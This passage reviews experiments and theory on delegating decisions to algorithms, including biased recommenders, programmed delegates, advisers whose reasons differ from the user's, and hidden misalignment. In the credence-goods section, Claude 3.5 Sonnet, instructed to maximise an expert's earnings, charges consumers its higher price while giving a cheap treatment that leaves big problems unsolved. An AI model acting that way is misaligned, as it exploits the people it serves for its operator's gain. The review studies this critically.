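Suraci and colleagues found that dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not a main reason for the difference. People mostly stuck with their first decision about whether to delegate. They became more likely to stop delegating after a lottery paid nothing, but only if they were using the preference-inferring algorithm. A zero payout can be bad luck with either algorithm, but it may be easier to blame on one whose reasoning is unclear, because the user can't tell whether it chose badly.

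### Delegates that do what people programmed, but not what they intended

An algorithm's choices can differ from people's preferences even when they set every rule themselves. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied this through a paid online experiment, run before December 2023, with 460 people in groups of four. Each person started with 40 coins worth 10 pence each and could contribute up to four coins in each of ten rounds. If a group contributed at least 80 coins in total, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 50% chance of losing everything.

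Some groups played for themselves. In others, each member had to programme a simple delegate before the game and could not change it during play. Members set its opening contribution, how it should respond to the others' average contribution in the previous round, and a total at which it would switch to a second set of responses. The delegates were fixed tables of rules and used no learning or language model. The researchers assigned people to use them, so the experiment tested the effects of delegation, not who chooses to delegate.

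Altogether, 42 of the 71 groups with delegates reached the target in the first game (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 groups without them (84%). The difference was clear when players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, and 91% of the groups that played for themselves succeeded. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, delegation made no significant difference to success, even though groups with delegates contributed more on average.

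If four delegates each contribute two coins in every round, the group reaches the target of 80 exactly. If one of them contributes only one coin in a single round, the total is 79, and everyone may lose their remaining money. A person watching would add the missing coin, but a delegate can do so only if its owner has anticipated the problem. Most participants also made their delegate's contributions depend on what others did, so they could not know in advance how much it would give.

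After seeing the results and how each member had programmed their delegate, participants played an unexpected second game with the same group. Members of groups that had failed greatly increased their contributions, while members of successful groups reduced theirs. With only three possible contributions, the average total fell from 92 coins to 80, almost exactly the target. Many groups still fell below the target, and delegation did not make groups more successful in the second game either.

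Terrucha and colleagues interpret the corrections as evidence that groups with delegates failed by mistake, not because their members wanted to gamble. This is plausible, since people who meant to gamble would have had less reason to raise their contributions afterwards. However, participants did not report what they wanted the delegate to do in each round, so the researchers inferred the gap between intentions and results rather than measuring it. These participants had good reason to be precise, unlike people who give a machine vague instructions so that it will cheat for them.

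### Can people detect a biased algorithm by using it?

An algorithm may also serve someone else's interests. A shopping site, for instance, can rank its own products above ones that would suit the customer better. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, reproduced this conflict with lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. In July 2024, 284 Americans first revealed how much risk they liked. They then made ten choices with each of two algorithms, each time picking a lottery themselves from a ranked list of ten, so the experiment tested advice-taking rather than delegation.

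One algorithm ranked lotteries by how well they suited the participant. The other, biased algorithm also counted the expected payout as a cost to the platform, so it favoured lotteries that the participant would like but that paid out less on average. If a cautious person liked a safe lottery worth $4 on average as much as a risky one worth $5, the biased algorithm would rank the safe one higher. Participants knew there were two algorithms, labelled 1 and 2, but Schleef did not tell them how they differed.

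People's behaviour shows that many noticed something was wrong. They took the top recommendation 44.6% of the time with the aligned algorithm but only 21.3% of the time with the biased one. With the biased algorithm, they also chose lotteries roughly two places further down the list. This protected them only partly, because the lotteries they chose still had an average payout about 70 cents lower than with the aligned algorithm, a loss worth about 57 cents after allowing for each person's attitude to risk.

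Participants could then pay to influence which algorithm would rank the last ten lists. Each algorithm started with a 50% chance, and moving the odds by one percentage point cost 2 cents out of a $1 allowance. On average, people spent 14 cents in favour of the aligned algorithm, counting payments for the biased one as negative. The amount was almost unrelated to how much each person gained from the aligned algorithm. Schleef concludes that letting consumers choose between recommendation systems may not be enough to protect them.

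The prices make this conclusion less certain. Spending the full dollar raised the chance of getting the aligned algorithm by 50 percentage points, so it was worth the money only if that algorithm added more than $2 to the bonus. The actual gain was about 70 cents. The average payment of 14 cents bought 7 percentage points, worth about 5 cents. At that gain, someone who knew which algorithm was better and cared only about money should have paid nothing. The payments therefore don't show whether people failed to notice the bias or noticed it and thought the price too high. Letting everyone pick an algorithm for free would have been a better test.

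Those who liked risk most spent the most on the aligned algorithm, nearly 40 cents, although this group was small. For someone who values an even chance of $10 or nothing as highly as a certain $8, Schleef's results imply that the biased algorithm reduced average winnings by about $1.20, but that the loss was only about 30 cents after allowing for her enjoyment of risk. People like her may have reacted more to the smaller winnings than to the poor fit with their preferences. If so, misalignment would be easier to notice when it costs people money than when it only leads to choices they would not have made themselves.

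### The right decision for the wrong reasons

An AI can also reach the decision a person favours for reasons she doesn't share, so its agreement with her on one decision may be a poor guide to what it will do in later ones. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people care about this. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. The participants received an hourly wage, and all their choices were hypothetical.

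In one dilemma, the user must decide whether to go to her friend Maya's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

- go, because being there shows Maya that you care (matches her decision and her reasons)
- go, because it will strengthen your reputation (matches only the decision)
- stay at home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself (matches only the reasons)

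Participants said which adviser they would ask about a similar decision of their own. They chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the one that matched only their decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may appreciate a different view if it is based on values they hold.

But two of the three advisers recommended the same decision, so people who wanted that recommendation had two advisers to choose from. Together, those two received 60% of the choices. Participants also never said what they would do in each dilemma; the researchers inferred it from the questionnaire. Someone who cares deeply about her friends might still have stayed at home to work, so some people who seemed to choose an adviser that disagreed with them may have agreed with it.

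Other evidence suggests that people like AI systems to agree with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people interacted with AI assistants that expressed different opinions and personalities. Participants consistently preferred the assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy.

Park and colleagues then asked participants whether they would use any of the same advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology, dividing a charity donation or screening job applicants. Participants refused all three advisers 12% of the time when they would only consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them on the same tasks. They refused all three 27% of the time when the adviser would draft messages that they could edit before sending, though the situations in that comparison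 were different.

Participants who were willing to let an adviser act chose each of the three about a third of the time. They did not favor the one that had matched both their decisions and their reasons, although a mismatch would matter most when they had given up the final say. They may not have noticed how the advisers differed, or they may have doubted that replies about birthday parties revealed much about how an adviser would screen job applicants. They could look back at the earlier replies but did not see how any adviser would handle the new tasks.

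## Do people delegate most where errors are costly and misalignment is hard to see?

Delegation is most dangerous when an error would do a lot of harm and the person can't see that the algorithm's goals differ from hers. No well-known experiment varies both conditions while measuring paid delegation, so nobody knows whether people delegate most then. But theory makes fairly clear predictions, and experiments on hard tasks and on answers that are difficult to check address parts of the question.

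### What each motive predicts

Suppose a woman wins a prize 60% of the time if she decides for herself. An algorithm that shares her goals would win it 70% of the time, and one that also serves its maker's interests would win it 40% of the time. Half of all algorithms are of each kind, and hers is misaligned. Delegating saves her effort worth 30 cents, so

expected gain from delegating = prize × (chance she gives the algorithm of winning − 0.6) + $0.30

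If she can see the misalignment, she gives the algorithm a 40% chance. If she can't see it but knows that half of algorithms are misaligned, she gives it 55%. If she wrongly assumes that it shares her goals, she gives it 70%. In the last two rows of the table, her beliefs are correct but she has an additional motive. One row subtracts 50 cents for the value she places on deciding herself. The other adds relief from blame worth a tenth of the prize, which she feels only if she can say that she didn't know about the misalignment.

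| | $1, visible | $1, hidden | $10, visible | $10, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff only, correct beliefs | +$0.10 | +$0.25 | −$1.70 | −$0.20 |
| Payoff only, mistaken beliefs | +$0.10 | +$0.40 | −$1.70 | +$1.30 |
| Wish for control | −$0.40 | −$0.25 | −$2.20 | −$0.70 |
| Wish to avoid blame | +$0.10 | +$0.35 | −$1.70 | +$0.80 |

If the decision-maker has correct beliefs and no other motive, she delegates only when the prize is small. If she has mistaken beliefs or wants to avoid blame, delegating appeals to her most when the prize is large and the misalignment is hidden, even though it then costs her $1.70 on average.

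Mistaken beliefs of this kind are plausible, since He and colleagues found that people foresaw at most a fifth of the gap between GPT-4o's choices and the average person's. The prediction about blame is less certain, because fear of blame could also reduce delegation. Irlenbusch cites evidence that experienced workers avoid algorithms more because they feel accountable for accepting bad advice.

Even for someone with correct beliefs, hiding the misalignment raises the expected gain by 15 cents when the prize is $1 and by $1.50 when it is $10. A sensible person would therefore also react more to hidden misalignment when more money was at stake. To show that people were making a mistake, an experiment would have to measure what they expected the algorithm to do as well as who delegated.

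### When is a misaligned delegate good enough?

People can gain from delegating to an algorithm that isn't perfectly aligned with them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically when they should delegate every possible decision and when they should delegate only some.

If the algorithm shares her goals, she should delegate everything only if she "totally trusts" its beliefs. This means that for any quantity X and any threshold t,

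her expectation of X, on learning that the algorithm expects at least t, ≥ t

That part of the result comes from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues. Herrmann and colleagues add the case in which goals differ. In that case, she should delegate everything only if, after learning the algorithm's beliefs and goals, she would never prefer one option to another unless the algorithm ranked them the same way. This is because, if they ranked two options in opposite orders, she should keep any decision where those were the only options.

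Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, a box is equally likely to contain −$5, $3 or $8, and Alice can open it or leave it shut. If she decides alone, she opens it and averages $2. Bob can decide for her after learning one amount the box does not contain. If he shared her goals, he would leave it shut only when −$5 and $3 were the remaining possibilities, and she would average $2.33. But opening the box is equally likely to be worth $4 more or $3 less to Bob than to Alice. She would average $1.92 if he decided, so she should decide for herself.

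If Bob's bias were less than $1 in either direction, it would never change his decision about this box, and Alice would gain the full 33 cents. She still couldn't let him decide everything, because with a bias of 50 cents in favour of opening, he would open a box that was certain to lose her 40 cents.

Herrmann and colleagues also conclude that Alice shouldn't delegate to the more biased Bob, but their scoring rule makes the difference look much larger, mainly because it penalises missed gains twice. Their example of a misaligned delegate worth having is unconvincing because Alice pays a fixed $50 for information that would be worth only about $29 to her even if Bob shared her goals exactly.

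Higher stakes don't necessarily make misalignment matter more. If the amounts in the box were a hundred times larger and Bob's bias stayed at a few dollars, like a flat commission, the bias would hardly matter. If it grew with the amounts, like a percentage commission, it would matter as much as before. But higher stakes do make it less safe for Alice to learn about Bob. Herrmann and colleagues note that trial and error becomes less useful as stakes rise, and experience is one of the main ways to discover a hidden bias.

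An algorithm may also have opportunities that a person lacks, which the paper calls reach. In another example, Alice can choose from three boxes and Bob from five. They have the same goals and knowledge, but Alice's boxes are worth 67 cents on average and Bob's are worth $1.90. She would gain by delegating even if he kept a dollar. Reach can also expose her to worse decisions than she would have faced alone.

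### Harder tasks

Experiments on difficult tasks approximate hidden misalignment, because people who can't solve a problem also struggle to judge someone else's answer. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) reported three online experiments with about 1,500 people, who had incentives to do well. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. The advice supposedly came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people.

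In the first experiment, all the advice was correct. Participants gave the crowd's advice about 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, and the algorithm's about 0.17 more. Most of the algorithm's increase therefore came from a greater willingness to take advice from either source. The additional increase for the algorithm was small but consistent, at 0.036 to 0.038 in all three experiments. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found either no such effect or the opposite.

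In the third experiment, half the advice was double the true number. People gave bad advice less weight than good advice. The difference was about 0.11 for advice from the crowd and 0.035 larger for advice from the algorithm. It also changed by 0.146 with difficulty, but the article doesn't make the direction clear. If Bogert and colleagues coded that estimate like the others, people stopped distinguishing good advice from bad on hard photographs.

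These participants were taking advice, so the results don't show that people delegate more when tasks are hard. The 2025 paper *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* cites a study by Jin and Uchida in which people said they were more inclined to delegate difficult tasks, but those were stated preferences.

### Answers that are costly to check

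Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, separated the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of checking an answer. Online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. People accepted its wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed route helped them catch its mistakes, because they could see where the route went through a wall. Listing the same route in words ("left, up, right") helped less.

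The fourth study comes closest to testing the stakes and the difficulty of spotting errors together. Its 114 participants solved large mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. Half of them saw highlighted routes, which made suggestions easier to check. Both the larger bonus and the highlighting made people accept fewer wrong suggestions. If the estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion would have about a 28% chance with the larger bonus, or about 8% with a highlighted route. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report whether the bonus mattered more when checking was easy.

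There is reason to expect that it would. Checking is worthwhile when

prize × chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check corrects the error > cost of checking

With a 50-cent prize and a 20% error rate, a check that corrects every error is worth 10 cents, and one that corrects only a quarter of errors is worth 2.5 cents. If either check takes effort worth 5 cents to a person, they should make the perfect check and skip the poor one. With a 1-cent prize, neither is worthwhile. Higher stakes should therefore lead to more checking mainly where checks are effective at correcting errors.

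Johnson's bone-disease experiment fits this explanation. When people had the right diagnosis and the AI had the wrong one, each additional standard deviation of time roughly tripled their odds of keeping the right one at low stakes. At high stakes, the estimates imply almost no benefit from extra time (odds ratio 3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1).

The film quiz run by Marcoccia and colleagues fits this pattern less well, because payment made participants ask for less advice about details they could hardly check. Participants may have doubted the AI from the start, in which case they had no need to check individual answers.

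### How difficulty can hide misalignment

The less certain people are of an answer, the more valuable advice is to them and the harder it is for them to detect bias in it. Suppose a shopper wants to know what a used camera is worth, and an algorithm secretly adds $10 to its estimates to benefit the seller. Apart from this bias, its errors have a standard deviation of $4. The shopper's own errors have a standard deviation of $4 for a familiar camera and $20 for an unfamiliar one.

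She gives the algorithm's estimate a weight of r / (1 + r), based on its apparent precision. She becomes suspicious only if the gap between its estimate and hers is larger than 95% of the gaps she would expect from an unbiased algorithm.

| | Familiar camera | Unfamiliar camera |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the algorithm's estimate | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Bias that reaches her final estimate | $5.00 | $9.60 |
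| Chance that she becomes suspicious | 42% | 8% |

With the unfamiliar camera, she relies on the algorithm almost completely and is barely more suspicious of it than she would be of an unbiased one (5%). Her greater reliance makes sense, because it would be justified if the algorithm were unbiased. She can't detect the bias by comparing the algorithm's estimate with her own, so she needs other information, such as who pays for the algorithm.

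This calculation does not include the camera's price. A decision's difficulty can vary independently of how much money is at stake, so experiments on difficulty cannot show how stakes affect delegation.

### The closest joint test

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. Consumers were equally likely to have a small or a big problem and didn't know which they had. If it was solved, they received 10 units minus the price. They could hire one of four experts or walk away with 1.6 units. Those who hired an expert had to accept whatever treatment the expert chose, so they were delegating a decision that affected their real payments.

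Some experts had handed their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and consumers could see which ones. In one part of the experiment, with about 300 consumers, the model had instructions to maximise the expert's earnings. Erlei told half of these consumers about this objective. Each consumer made one choice in a market where experts could leave the problem unsolved and another in a market where a liability rule forced experts to solve it.

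| | No liability, objective hidden | No liability, objective revealed | Liability, objective hidden | Liability, objective revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired any expert | 70% | 56% | 79% | 76% |
| Chose a human, among those who hired | 20% | 53% | 40% | 49% |
| Hired an expert who used the model | 56% | 26% | 47% | 39% |

The last row follows from the other two if the second covers only consumers who hired someone, as Erlei's test statistics suggest. Hiding the selfish objective raised use of the model by 30 percentage points when consumers were unprotected, but by less than 10 when the liability rule limited the harm. Consumers used the model most when they had no liability protection and its objective was hidden. Without liability, the model always charged its higher price but gave the cheap treatment, which solved only small problems. Hiring it was therefore worth nothing on average,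 compared with 1.6 units for walking away.

The joint hypothesis predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The model charged less than most human experts when there was no liability rule, and Erlei thinks this attracted consumers who didn't know its objective. Even if consumers had correct beliefs about the model, hiding its objective would have a larger effect where they had more to lose. The experiment didn't measure what consumers expected the model to do, and Erlei didn't test whether the effect of hiding the objective differed between the two markets. The liability rule also changed only consumers' exposure to harm, not the value of a solved problem.

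### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would vary the prize ($1 or $10) and whether participants can see the algorithm's objective. Participants would choose between two products, one of which would win them the prize, or let an algorithm choose for them. They would all know that the algorithm forecasts the winning product correctly 70% of the time, much as *Adapting to the algorithm* told participants that a decision aid was right 70% of the time. Participants in the proposed test would also know that half of the algorithms choose the product most likely to win, while the other half favour a sponsor's product. Only those in the visible condition would learn which kind they had. The algorithms would then forecast equally well and differ only in how they used their forecasts.

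Participants would also predict how often their algorithm would pick the sponsor's product, and earn money for accurate predictions. Ellis and Huang similarly paid people to guess how many of their choices each AI agent would match. Half the participants would make these predictions before deciding whether to delegate and half afterwards, in case one answer influences the other.

If people delegate with $10 at stake and underestimate how often the algorithm favours the sponsor, mistaken beliefs are the likely cause. If they predict its choices correctly and delegate anyway, they must have another motive. Adding a human delegate with the same accuracy and objective would help separate a wish for control from a dislike of algorithms. A test for blame avoidance would need to give the prize to someone else, who can penalise the person who delegated.

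The main difficulty is the number of participants. The effect of interest is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (hidden − visible, at $10) − (hidden − visible, at $1)

where each term is the share of people who delegate. If about half delegate in every condition and each has n participants, this estimate has a standard error of √(4 × 0.25 / n), or 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

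n = (2.8 / 0.10)² = 784

people per condition are necessary to detect an interaction of 10 percentage points. That makes 3,136 people with misaligned algorithms, four times as many as a simple comparison of two groups would need to detect a 10-point difference. Participants in the visible condition who had an aligned algorithm would come on top of that. With 75 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only an interaction of about 32 points, and with 150, about 23.

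If 55% of the 3,136 participants won, the prizes would cost about $9,500. Raising the larger prize to $100 would test much more strongly whether stakes matter, but it would bring the total to about $87,000. Researchers could save money by having each person decide at both prizes and paying for one decision at random. If the correlation between a person's two decisions were 0.5, 784 people in total would be enough. But participants who saw both prizes might react to the contrast between them, and most people deciding whether to delegate never see such a contrast.
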